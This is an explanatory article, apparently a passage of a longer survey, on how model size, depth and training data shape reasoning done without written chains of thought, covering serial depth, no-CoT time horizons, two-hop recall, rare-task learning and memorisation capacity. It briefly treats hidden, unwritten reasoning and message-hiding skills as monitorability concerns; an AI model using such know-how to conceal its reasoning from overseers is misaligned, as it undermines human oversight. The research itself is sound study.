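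Newer models may use their layers differently. Wang and colleagues report that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 have adopted related residual designs. But Block AttnRes and mHC, which are derived from Full AttnRes and HC, performed best at 20 and 24 layers and did not keep improving with depth. In the 32-layer version of Block AttnRes, the first eight layers mostly reread the token embeddings instead of using the output of earlier layers.

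## Problems solved without written reasoning

Averages over ordinary text can miss a long computation that a model carries out only when a question requires it. A behavioural test avoids this problem by making the model answer immediately, without a chain of thought. Any intermediate results must then exist inside the network, so the questions the model gets right show what it can work out there. The main difficulty is that the model may remember the answer instead of working it out.

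Google DeepMind researchers Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculated how long such an internal computation can be in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break a model down into elementary operations on at most two numbers, then count the operations on the longest path from the input to the next token. Width adds little to this path because a circuit can add pairs of numbers simultaneously, so a sum of $n$ numbers takes $\log_2 n$ rounds. That is 10 rounds at a width of 1,024 and 12 at a width of 4,096, whereas doubling the number of layers doubles the path. The upper bound is 4,490 operations for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and 11,662, or 2.6 times as many, for the 27-billion-parameter version.

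### How to measure a time horizon

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks. The questions cover mathematics, coding, general knowledge, software tool use, and safety-relevant skills such as hiding a message in a text. Prompts and restrictions on the output format stopped the models from writing any reasoning before the answer.

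To put such different questions on one scale, the researchers used the time a person needs with a calculator, pencil and paper. They had timings for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others. For the rest, they relied on estimates from Claude Opus 4.7, which saw examples of human times first. They then fitted a curve for each model, following a method from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. If a question takes a person time $t$, the model's chance of success is

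$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of $t$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as questions get longer. At $t = h$ the chance of success is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. With $\beta = 1$ and a horizon of three minutes, a model would solve 75% of one-minute questions and 25% of nine-minute ones.

GPT-5.5 has a horizon of about three minutes. Across the whole series, the horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. The study shows that the horizon has grown, but the interval is too wide to establish how fast. Over seven years, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 115 if it doubled every 373 days, about 13 if every 691 days, and about 40,000 if every 167 days.

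Human time is an odd unit for a neural network, so Ward and colleagues also measured difficulty in reasoning tokens. They had o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning, attempt each question eight times and counted the tokens in its shortest correct attempt, dropping questions it never solved. On this scale, GPT-5.5 has a horizon of about 1,500 tokens, and the horizon doubled every 437 days (341 to 571). This interval is narrower than the one for human time partly because the researchers allowed for uncertainty in the human times but not in the token counts.

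Using only questions with measured human times, leaving out any one model, or adding tasks with long answers had little effect on the trend. The doubling time ranged from 246 to 387 days across individual subject areas.

### Memorisation and written reasoning

A model could also extend its horizon by memorising more answers. Ward and colleagues reply that some of their benchmark questions test factual recall but many need reasoning, so the horizon is a good but imperfect measure of reasoning. The similar trends across subject areas support them, since factual recall alone is unlikely to improve mathematics and coding at much the same rate. But memory can also help with reasoning questions. A model that has stored the product of two common numbers, or the solution to a standard type of problem, skips steps that a person has to take. The study doesn't estimate how much of the growth in the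 horizon comes from memorisation.

Models that may write out their reasoning have improved faster. METR found that their time horizon on software tasks doubled every 182 days. Until GPT-4, horizons with and without a chain of thought grew at similar rates. Ward and colleagues say the rates later differed because most gains since GPT-4 have come from reasoning in text, not from more reasoning within a forward pass. This fits what Hu and colleagues found in the R1-Distill models, which solve much harder problems than their base models without a greater effective depth. However, the comparison of doubling times is rough because the two measurements used different tasks as well as different ways of answering.

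Greenblatt's earlier work, which Ward and colleagues extended, gave a horizon of about 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. This figure isn't directly comparable with the three minutes for the later GPT-5.5, because a model's horizon can differ between subjects. Greenblatt measured only mathematics, while the GPT-5.5 figure covers a mixture of subjects. Horizons also depend on the reference person's solving time, so they would all halve if that person worked twice as fast. The series from Ward and colleagues ends with GPT-5.5, so it doesn't show whether later models such as OpenAI's Astra continue the trend.

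### What the trend says about size

Developers don't disclose the parameter counts of most frontier models, so nobody outside the companies can plot the horizon against size. Newer models were also trained on more and better data and with different methods, so a model from 2026 may do better than one from 2023 with the same number of parameters.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) report in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that serial depth in open-weight models closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. They quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the computational depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If the horizon doubled about once a year, it grew roughly eightfold in the three years after GPT-4, so depth can't have grown in proportion.

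A small increase in depth could still have a large effect, because the time a person needs for a task is not proportional to the number of steps that must wait for earlier results. A person adding 64 numbers performs 63 additions one after another, while a circuit that adds them in pairs needs six rounds. With 128 numbers, the person takes about twice as long, but the circuit needs only one more round. The horizon could therefore double with little extra depth, provided the model has enough width to do the rest of the work in parallel.

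Added layers, added width, more stored knowledge or better training could explain the trend. To separate these explanations, researchers have to test models that differ in size but otherwise had the same training on questions with a known number of steps.

### Recognising a person and using the result

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama-2 models on 45,595 two-hop prompts, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To complete this prompt, a model has to recognise that the singer is Stevie Wonder and then recall who his mother is.

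For the first hop, the researchers applied the logit lens to the last token of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and measured the probability of the first token of the singer's name. They checked whether this probability was higher than after a phrase describing someone else, which they made by changing either the song ("the singer of 'Thriller'") or the relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"). If the description had no effect, the probability would be higher half the time.

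To test the second hop, they moved the hidden state $x$ at that token a tiny distance in the direction that most increases $r(x)$, the log probability of the name:

$$x' = x + \alpha \nabla r(x)$$

They then checked whether the model's completion became more like its completion of "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", as it should if the model uses its recognition of Stevie Wonder to find his mother. The chance rate is again one half. The table gives the share of prompts that passed at the best layer.

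| Llama-2 model | First hop, song changed | First hop, relation changed | Second hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 13B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 70B | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.61 |

Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second, and the same difference appears across the 52 types of question. When the song (or other starting item) was changed, the number of types that passed the first-hop test more than 80% of the time rose from 18 in the smallest model to 34 in the largest. For the second hop, the number fell from 10 to 5. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, has 80 layers and the smallest has 32, so a shortage of layers is unlikely to explain the lack of progress on the second hop.

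The test records only whether a tiny change helps, not how much, and it uses the first token of a name to represent the person. It also examines only one layer and one token at a time, while a larger model may spread the second hop over several layers or tokens. Yang and colleagues therefore say their figures may be a lower bound. But they also cite behavioural results with the same pattern, in which accuracy on single facts rose faster with model size than accuracy on questions that combine them.

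### Two hops with the facts in the prompt

Llama-2 had to retrieve both facts from its parameters, so its failures could come from missing or badly placed knowledge. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, removed that possibility by putting the facts in the prompt. The prompt gives the birth years of three people and, for each of three other people, which of the first three was born in the same year. The model has to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time.

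Allen-Zhu trained the models from scratch on a trillion tokens of the same web text, with the same order of data within each size. The standard transformers had these shapes:

| Parameters | Layers | Width | Two-hop accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 24 | 2,048 | Within 5 points of guessing |
| 3 billion | 26 | 3,072 | Within 5 points of guessing |
| 8 billion | 32 | 4,096 | About 50% |

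All three sizes were nearly perfect when the prompt stated the year directly, so reading the facts was not the obstacle. The largest model lost most of its advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text were mixed in.

A model could reach 50% accuracy by solving a quarter of the questions and guessing the rest, since $0.25 + 0.75/3 = 0.5$. It could also do so without ever finding the answer, by always ruling out one of the three years and guessing between the other two. The improvement at 8 billion parameters is therefore weak evidence of a new two-step computation. It also doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because width grew too.

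The smaller models almost certainly had enough layers. Yao and colleagues trained three-layer models to answer two-hop questions with 96% accuracy. Allen-Zhu reports nearly perfect scores on a synthetic multi-hop task from a model with under 100 million parameters, though it included a small addition that mixes each token's state with those of the three tokens before it. In both cases, the training data contained many multi-hop examples. Allen-Zhu concludes that models learn the skill too slowly from ordinary web text and recommends adding reasoning examples early in training. On this view, a larger model needs fewer examples to learn a skill that a smaller one could also learn.

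### People who never appear in combined facts

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, used stored facts to test the role of training data. They wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, giving each person details such as a birthday, a university and an employer, as well as a friend and an enemy. Some people also appeared in text that combined two facts, such as the birthday of somebody's friend. The others appeared only in plain biographies. After this training, the researchers fine-tuned the models on questions about the first group.

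For people from the second group, three sizes of GPT-2 did equally badly on two-hop questions:

| Parameters | Single facts | Two hops |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 93% | 1% |
| 354 million | 94% | 1% |
| 774 million | 94% | 1% |

The largest of these models has 36 layers and the smallest 12, so neither more parameters nor more depth helped. For people who had appeared in combined facts, accuracy on two-hop questions reached 76% in the best of nine training conditions. Accuracy depended on how the text expressed the combination. It stayed at 2% with sentences that named the person in the middle ("X's friend Y was born on ...") but rose to 54% with sentences that omitted the name, perhaps because the questions omit it too. Three-hop accuracy stayed at 1% or 2% throughout.

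Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models lacked exposure, not capacity. Their comparison of model sizes supports this only for people the models never saw in combination, where accuracy was at the floor. It doesn't show whether a larger model would do better with the other group, where accuracy had room to improve. All three models are also very small by current standards.

### Why a fact may have to be stored twice

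As in the Pushkin example, a model can store both facts and still fail because the second one is in the wrong layers. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) studied large pretrained models and described a sequence in which the model first identifies the person who links the two facts, then passes the result to the last token, where later layers retrieve the answer.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught an eight-layer model a large set of invented facts, only some of which appeared in two-hop training examples. The model could later combine facts in new ways if the fact needed for the second hop had appeared in such examples. If it had seen that fact only on its own, its accuracy stayed near chance, however long it was trained.

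Even when the model failed a two-hop question, the intermediate person could be read from its internal state by layer 5. The failures came from what the upper layers had learned. When the model answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output. Zhang and colleagues showed this by fitting a linear map from layer 5 to the final layer, which reproduced the final state almost perfectly for single facts but much less well for two-hop questions. Answering single-fact questions therefore did not require the upper layers to learn to look up facts.

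The researchers then made the top four layers share their parameters with the bottom four, so that the model ran the same four layers twice. It now answered all types of two-hop question, including those it had failed before. The change kept the same depth and halved the number of different layers, so the original model had not failed for lack of depth or parameters.

Without such sharing, a model would need a second copy of each fact in its later layers. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, found evidence for this by measuring how much information models of different sizes could store. Models that answered two-hop questions directly behaved as if they had to learn every fact twice, while those that wrote out the intermediate step behaved as if they learned it once. Probes did not confirm that there were two copies.

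A second copy of each fact takes storage, which a larger model has more of. For example, a world of 250 people with 10 relations each has 2,500 facts. Storing every fact twice takes 5,000 entries, while memorising the answer to every two-hop question would take 25,000. A model with room for the second copies can therefore answer far more questions than it could by memorising the answers. Extra parameters would then let a model follow longer chains by storing more, without adding a layer. Johnston and colleagues also found settings in which very small models kept memorising separate answers even though combining facts would have worked better.

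Larger pretrained models still fail when the second copy of a fact is probably missing. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, fine-tuned on invented facts, could not combine two of them but could sometimes combine one with a real fact. Real facts have usually appeared many times in pretraining, in many contexts, so a model has had more chances to store them where a second hop can use them. This may also be why recent models do well on Greenblatt's questions about well-known facts.

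### More success without deeper computation

Csordás and colleagues found that their depth score did not rise for harder questions, which seems to conflict with the growth of the horizon. Part of the conflict disappears because the depth score compares easy and hard questions within one model, while the horizon compares different models. A newer model could process every question with the same sequence of layers and still solve more of the hard ones.

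Greater reliability at each step would produce that result. If a question takes six steps and a model gets each right 80% of the time, it succeeds in 26% of cases ($0.8^6$). At 95% per step, it succeeds in 74%, which crosses the 50% line with no additional step. The rise in Llama-2's first-hop results is an example of a single step becoming more reliable, although the next step did not improve.

Parallel computation would also reconcile the findings. Where a shortcut lets one more round double the length of the chain, a much harder question may need only a few more layers, too few to show up in the depth score. Second copies of facts would have a similar effect, because they change what the later layers contain but not how many of them a question uses. To the extent that newer models recall answers, they don't need to work through a chain.

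Some questions may also receive a longer computation that the score doesn't detect. Curth and colleagues saw signs of this in several models, where answers to longer chains of family relations emerged at later layers. Researchers outside OpenAI can't inspect GPT-5.5's activations, so they can't check whether its three-minute answers come from the same behaviour.

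## Rare tasks and stored facts that only larger models learn

In the GPT-2 models that Karmim and colleagues trained, the ability to combine two facts depended on the training text, and a sixfold increase in size made no difference. But size and training text often interact, so a large model can learn a task that appears too rarely in the text for a small model to learn. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) explain this with a mathematical model simple enough to solve exactly, then test the explanation on language models.

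### Whether more training could replace size

A small model may fail at a task only because it hasn't trained for long enough. Huang and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole explanation. They start from a standard formula for how the loss depends on the number of parameters $N$ and the amount of training data $D$:

$$L = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Unlimited data removes the last term, but the term for size remains. The researchers take $\alpha \approx 0.46$ and $\beta \approx 0.51$. If a developer divides a fixed amount of computation between size and data in the best way, the data term is $\alpha/\beta \approx 0.9$ times the size term. A large model with $N_l$ parameters then has a removable loss of about $1.9\,A/N_l^{\alpha}$. A small model with $N_s$ parameters and unlimited data still does worse if

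$$\left(\frac{N_l}{N_s}\right)^{0.46} > 1.9$$

which is true when the large model has more than about four times as many parameters. The exact factor depends on the exponents, and the researchers acknowledge that the formula may not hold for unlimited data. It also describes only the total loss, so it doesn't identify what the small model fails to learn.

### The utility rule

To find that out, Huang and colleagues studied a linear model that does several regression tasks, each of which involves predicting some numbers from an input. Task $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the training examples. Its features have importances $\lambda_{k,1}, \lambda_{k,2}, \ldots$ in decreasing order, where a feature's importance is how much representing it reduces the model's error on that task. No two tasks share a feature. The model compresses every input into $N$ numbers, where $N$ is the model's width, and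 each task has its own readout from those numbers.

Representing the $j$-th feature of task $k$ therefore lowers the average loss by

$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k \lambda_{k,j}$$

which the researchers call the feature's utility. They prove that the loss is lowest when the model keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility, and that it gains nothing by mixing features together.

Suppose a common task makes up 92% of the examples and a rare one 8%, and the $j$-th feature of each has an importance of $1/j^2$. The utilities for the common task are 0.92, 0.23, 0.102, 0.058 and so on, and those for the rare task are 0.08, 0.02, 0.009 and so on. Ranked together, they begin 0.92, 0.23, 0.102, 0.08. The rare task's first feature ranks fourth, so a model needs a width of at least 4 to learn any of that task.

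| Width | Common features learned | Rare features learned | Error left on the common task | Error left on the rare task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 17% | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 17% | 39% |
| 8 | 6 | 2 | 9% | 24% |
| 13 | 10 | 3 | 6% | 17% |

Increasing the width from 3 to 4 removes most of the error on the rare task and none on the common one. The order of learning doesn't depend on frequency alone, because the later features of a common task can have lower utility than the first features of a rare one. When Huang and colleagues varied how many features each task needed, the models learned some features of rarer tasks before less important features of more common tasks.

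The researchers checked the rule by training such models on 32 tasks. In the simplest version, each task had a single feature, so a model of width $N$ should learn exactly the $N$ most common tasks. The results matched this prediction, apart from small deviations due to gaps between the widths they tried. The measured loss also matched the prediction when tasks had several features. Training up to ten times longer did not lower this loss, so, at least in this setting, the narrow models did not fail for lack of training.

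The exact count doesn't carry over to language models, because a linear model of width $N$ can hold only $N$ features, while a language model can hold more through superposition. The ranking is more likely to carry over.

### How common tasks erase rare ones

The utility rule describes the best solution for each width, but not how training reaches it. At each training step, the gradient gives the parameter change that would most quickly reduce the loss on a batch of examples. A batch that contains the rare task moves the parameters towards a rare feature. Later batches without the task may move them back, an effect called gradient interference.

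Huang and colleagues work through the smallest case, a model with one neuron and two tasks. Let $\theta$ be the angle by which the neuron has turned from the common task's feature towards the rare one's. If the angle is small, each update for the common task multiplies it by $1 - 2\eta$, where $\eta$ is the size of a training step. After $G$ such updates,

$$\theta_G \approx (1 - 2\eta)^G\, \theta_0$$

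With $\eta = 0.01$, a hundred updates on the common task leave 13% of the original angle, so the neuron is almost back where it started when the next rare example arrives. In a model with two neurons, each neuron specialised in one task and the model retained both tasks.

Width helps in two ways. First, it shrinks the updates from the common tasks, whose size depends on how much of those tasks the model has yet to represent. If $\delta$ is the part of their signal that is still missing and $\lambda_1$ is the highest utility among their features, the gradient from the common tasks is at most $2\sqrt{\lambda_1 \delta}$. A wider model that reduces $\delta$ to a hundredth reduces this limit to a tenth.

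The other benefit is that a rare feature has a weaker competitor to displace. Suppose that a model of width $N$ represents only common features, the weakest of which has utility $\mu_N$. Turning that direction by an angle $\theta$ towards a rare feature changes the loss by

$$\Delta L = (\mu_N - \pi_r \lambda_r)\sin^2\theta$$

where $\pi_r \lambda_r$ is the utility of the rare feature. In the example with two tasks, the weakest common feature at width 3 has a utility of 0.102. Turning it towards the rare feature raises the loss, because $0.102 - 0.08$ is positive, and training reverses the change. At width 4, the weakest of four common features has a utility of 0.058. The difference is now negative, so the same turn lowers the loss and the rare feature takes over.

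Huang and colleagues tested whether models forget a rare task between examples by varying only the task's spacing and keeping its overall frequency constant. They withheld the task for $G$ steps, then put all the withheld examples into one batch. For a task that makes up 6 in 10,000 examples, with a batch size of 512 and $G = 1{,}280$, that batch contains nearly 400 rare examples.

Narrow models learned some of the rare task at each injection and lost almost all of it before the next, while wide models kept part of each gain and built on it. Longer gaps between injections worsened results at every width, but much more in narrow models. Spacing alone could account for some of this effect, since 400 examples in one batch produce one update, while the same examples spread over many batches produce many. The loss of signal between injections is better evidence of forgetting because it doesn't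 depend on comparing different spacings.

### Invented tasks in ordinary training text

Huang and colleagues then trained five sizes of OLMo from scratch on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, into which they inserted examples of tasks they had invented.

| Name | Parameters | Layers | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4M | 7 million | 8 | 64 |
| 20M | 29 million | 16 | 192 |
| 300M | 371 million | 16 | 1,024 |
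| 1B | 1.3 billion | 16 | 2,048 |
| 4B | 4.7 billion | 16 | 4,096 |

They picked 100 tokens at random and gave each a hidden value from 0 to 99. Each example has two of these tokens and an answer. In the comparison task, the answer indicates whether the first token's value is lower than the second's, as in "address analyze pony", where "pony" stands for true. In the addition task, the answer is the token whose value is the sum of the first two values, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more, so 60 and 70 give 30.

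Each task has 10,000 possible pairs. The researchers trained the models on half and tested them on the other half, so the models couldn't answer the test pairs by memorising the training pairs. Guessing would be right about half the time on comparison and 1% of the time on addition.

Task frequencies ranged from $7.8 \times 10^{-3}$ to $2.4 \times 10^{-8}$, or from roughly a thousand examples per batch to one every ten batches. At the lowest frequency, training includes one example per roughly 42 million tokens, or about 5,000 in a full run.

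The larger models learned comparison at frequencies where the smaller ones failed, and their accuracy rose on both the training and test pairs. On addition, only the larger models at the higher frequencies showed grokking, a delayed jump in accuracy on new examples after a model has memorised its training examples.

When the researchers varied the frequency of the comparison task, models learned the more frequent versions first. The researchers also tracked two similar tasks that occur in ordinary text, one of which was completing "it has increased from 40 to" with a larger number. These natural tasks helped them choose realistic frequencies for the invented ones, though they could estimate only a lower bound on how often the natural tasks occur.

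The spacing of examples also mattered. Huang and colleagues kept the total number of examples the same but varied the gaps between them, from one example in every batch to 10 every 10 batches, and so on up to 100 every 100 batches. Long gaps led to higher loss on the task, but short gaps made almost no difference.

These experiments leave open whether the small models could learn the rare tasks with longer training. In the linear setting, the researchers trained the small models far longer than the large ones, but they didn't do that here. Larger models may just need fewer examples to learn the same tasks.

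### Finding the features that the tasks need

If larger models succeed because they can represent more features, they should have features for rare tasks that small models lack. Huang and colleagues looked for these features with distributed alignment search, a method that finds directions in the hidden state by testing how they affect the output.

For the comparison task, suppose the model compares a token of value 30 with one of value 50, for which the correct answer is "true". The researchers take the hidden state from another run, whose first token has value 80, and copy only its component along a candidate direction into the original run. If that direction carries the first token's value, the model should now output "false", as it would for 80 and 50. They found a single direction in the first layer for which such swaps worked 96% of the time. The model therefore places the tokens in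 order along a line and uses their positions to answer.

They then measured how well a linear regression could recover this order from each model's hidden states. Every regression used the 50 directions along which those states vary most, so the regressions for wider models had no extra weights to fit.

For addition, they relied on earlier work showing that models often represent the numbers as waves, with each value at its own point in a repeating cycle. In each layer, they counted the waves that accounted for more than twice their expected share of the variation, then added up the counts. This measure is weaker evidence because it detects a pattern without testing whether the model uses it. Adding up the counts also puts the 4M model at a disadvantage, since it has only half as many layers.

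On both tasks, larger models and models trained on more examples developed the features sooner, and the features were strongest in models with high test accuracy. One would expect this if extra capacity goes into more features.

### Measuring the interference

Huang and colleagues also measured gradients in three of the models as they trained on ordinary text, with 100 comparison examples every 100 batches. They looked at the neurons with the largest gradients in the first layer's MLP, because that MLP had the strongest effect on the answers. They used the gradient over all 10,000 comparison examples as a reference direction for the task, and calculated its cosine similarity with each batch's gradient and with the part of that gradient that came from ordinary text.

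| Model | Whole batch, when it contains the task | Ordinary text only |
|---|---|---|
| 20M | Fluctuates widely | 0.10 ± 0.09 |
| 300M | 0.04 ± 0.04 | Near zero |
| 1B | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.00 ± 0.02 |

In the 1B model, ordinary text hardly moves these neurons along the task direction, so it should neither teach the model the task nor erase it. In the 20M model, ordinary text moves them a lot, by amounts that vary greatly from batch to batch.

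The average of 0.10 is puzzling as a sign of interference, because a positive similarity means that an update for ordinary text also moves the neurons in a direction that helps the task. Erasing the task would require a negative similarity. The researchers attribute the value to random collisions between the directions. If so, the spread of 0.09 matters more than the average, because some updates would help the task and others would harm it, making the small model's progress unstable.

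Width alone explains some of this difference, because the typical overlap between random directions is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of dimensions. Each neuron in the 1B model has about 11 times as many weights as one in the 20M model. If the researchers used the same number of neurons in both, random overlaps should be about 3.3 times smaller in the larger model. The measured spread is 4.5 times smaller. So a wider model may have less interference largely because its updates have more directions in which to differ, without any special mechanism that protects rare tasks.

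### What the experiments leave open

These models were scaled almost entirely in width. From 20M to 4B, the parameter count grows about 164-fold, but the number of layers stays at 16. Extra layers therefore can't explain why the larger of these models learn rarer tasks. The study is also a poor test of what depth adds, because the comparison task needs little depth. The order of the tokens is already present in the first layer.

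Huang and colleagues say their account does not fully explain scaling. Small models may be unable to represent some tasks at all, and larger models may also learn more from each example. The researchers did not test models above 4 billion parameters or models trained for unusually long. They chose task frequencies similar to those of tasks that OLMo learns from ordinary text, so much rarer tasks might behave differently. They varied task complexity, meaning the number of features a task needs, only in the linear model, because complexity is hard to define for a natural task.

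There are also remedies other than size. The researchers note that adding more examples of a task may take fewer resources than enlarging the model. Other methods change the gradients directly, by removing the part of one task's update that conflicts with another's. Smaller models may therefore be able to learn a task that only large models learn from a given training text.

### How many facts a model can store

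Facts are the extreme case of rare tasks, because learning one helps little with learning the next. Capacity for facts can be measured in bits. A fact with 300 equally likely values, such as one of 300 universities, carries $\log_2 300 \approx 8.2$ bits.

Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured this capacity in 2024, in an earlier part of the *Physics of Language Models* series. They trained models on datasets of biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each biography gives a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. The place of work depends on the employer, and the other details are chosen at random. Apart from the name, a biography contains about 48 bits of information. They used the accuracy of a model's predictions to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored.

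Models stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times in varied wording, and about 1 bit per parameter after only 100 exposures. The 2-bit figure held for models of many depths and widths, even those without MLP layers. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits after training did not reduce capacity, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter using data that contain nothing to learn except the data themselves. Their training sequences were 64 tokens long, with each token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token carries 11 bits and a sequence 704, so a set of $n$ sequences contains $704n$ bits. The amount a model has memorised is this total minus the number of bits still needed to encode the sequences with the model's help:

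$$\text{memorised} = 704\,n - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(-\log_2 p(x_i)\bigr)$$

Here $p(x_i)$ is the probability the model gives to sequence $x_i$. As the researchers enlarged the dataset, the amount the model memorized rose and then levelled off, and they took this plateau as the model's capacity. A model with 6.9 million parameters reached 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete sequences. Moving from 16-bit to 32-bit parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision was not used to store data.

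The two estimates differ partly because they count different things. Allen-Zhu counts facts from biographies that a model can later use to answer questions. Morris and colleagues count any improvement in predicting a training sequence, including a slightly better guess at a token that the model would still get wrong. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. The number of bits per parameter varies more than fourfold with the method, but in all three studies capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

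For a model with 1 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, the estimates imply:

| Estimate | 1 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu, 100 exposures (1 bit) | 1 billion bits | 70 billion bits |
| Allen-Zhu, 1,000 exposures (2 bits) | 2 billion bits | 140 billion bits |
| Morris and colleagues (3.6 bits) | 3.6 billion bits | 252 billion bits |

At 2 bits per parameter, the smaller model could hold roughly 40 million of the invented biographies. Allen-Zhu and his co-author estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

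These are upper limits for models that only store data. Morris and colleagues measured models with at most 20 million parameters, so applying their figure to a model with 70 billion is a large extrapolation. Real models also have to learn grammar and reasoning, and many facts appear in their training data far fewer than 100 times.

Irrelevant text lowers the amount further. When Allen-Zhu mixed one part useful biographies with seven parts junk, models that had seen each useful fact 100 times stored a twentieth as much about those people as they did without the junk. With 1,000 exposures, the loss was only a factor of 1.3. Adding a special token at the start of every useful text reduced the twentyfold loss to twofold. A large model may therefore know an obscure fact that a small one doesn't, even if the small one has free capacity in principle, because ordinary training text fills that capacity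 inefficiently.

### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

If capacity grows with size, what a model knows should indicate how large it is. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) used this idea to estimate the size of models whose developers have not disclosed it. Li's "probes" are questions put to a model, not classifiers trained on its activations. The 1,400 questions span seven tiers of obscurity, and the harder ones cover facts such as the year a little-known university opened or the specialism of a computer scientist with few citations.

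Li tested 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size raised the share of correct answers by about 16 percentage points, and size accounted for 91% of the variation between models. The increase depended strongly on the tier:

| Tier | Gain in accuracy per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|
| 1 (best-known facts) | 7 points |
| 2 | 14 points |
| 3 | 28 points |
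| 4 | 30 points |
| 5 | 22 points |
| 6 | 8 points |
| 7 (most obscure facts) | 2 points |

Almost every model stores the facts in the first tier, and hardly any open model stores those in the last. The gains come mostly from the tiers in between, where larger models store facts that smaller ones don't. This resembles the utility rule, with the cutoff moving towards rarer facts as models grow.

Accuracy rises in a straight line with the logarithm of model size partly because of how Li built the test. Li sorted the questions into tiers by which of six reference models could answer them, and five of those were open models ranging from 0.5 billion to a trillion parameters. Every tier has equal weight, so a model that reaches the next size level answers about one more tier of questions. The line is still informative because models from many other developers also fall close to it.

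An early version of the paper estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the code for a blog post, *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, and found two main problems. The first was in the scoring, which subtracted a point for each wrong answer. The code raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it did not. This helped small models most, because they give many wrong answers. On average, models below a billion parameters scored about 0.05 with the adjustment and −0.39 without it, while the largest open models changed only from 0.57 to 0.51. The adjustment made the line too flat, so a high score corresponded to a much larger model.

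The second problem was that 131 questions, or 9.4%, were ambiguous or had a wrong reference answer. Some asked about a researcher who shares a name with another, and one asked which country a cape is in when several capes have that name. With both problems corrected, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence take the change as evidence that the method is too sensitive to such choices, and don't present the new estimate as the true size.

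Li's revised version no longer subtracts points for wrong answers and drops 89 of the questions. It estimates that GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The interval may be too narrow, because only two of the open models used for calibration have more than about a trillion parameters. The method also underestimates the size of models that often decline to answer. It estimates 236 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.8 and about 1.3 trillion for the earlier Opus 4.6, a difference Li attributes to more frequent refusals, not a smaller model. The estimates are therefore much too rough to show how the no-chain-of-thought time horizon depends on size.

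The findings about open models are better supported. Benjamin and Lawrence confirmed that factual recall rises with the logarithm of model size, and that newer models recall no more of these facts than older ones of the same size. In Li's data, by contrast, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about two percentage points a month for models of a fixed size. Better training can therefore largely replace extra parameters on such questions, but apparently not for obscure facts.

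Both analyses also found that recall in mixture-of-experts models depends more on the total number of parameters than on the number used for each token. The critics add that the difference is smaller than it looks, because the number used for each token covers only a narrow range. Allen-Zhu's experiments also suggest that total size matters more. An ordinary model stored only 1.3 times as much as a model of the same total size that used 8.8% of its parameters at a time.

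### What a probe for a common feature misses

In the example with two tasks, the most useful feature of the common task is present at every width in the table. A probe for it would give a perfect result at both width 3 and width 13, although the error on the rare task fell from 100% to 17% between those widths. The probe correctly measures the feature it was fitted to, but the features that the wider model gained are in other directions.

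The same problem arises on a larger scale with stored facts. At 2 bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model can store 138 billion more bits than a 1-billion-parameter model. Recognising French or an extraverted statement requires almost none of this extra capacity. A truth probe responds to some of the added knowledge, but its score combines thousands of facts and doesn't show which are new.

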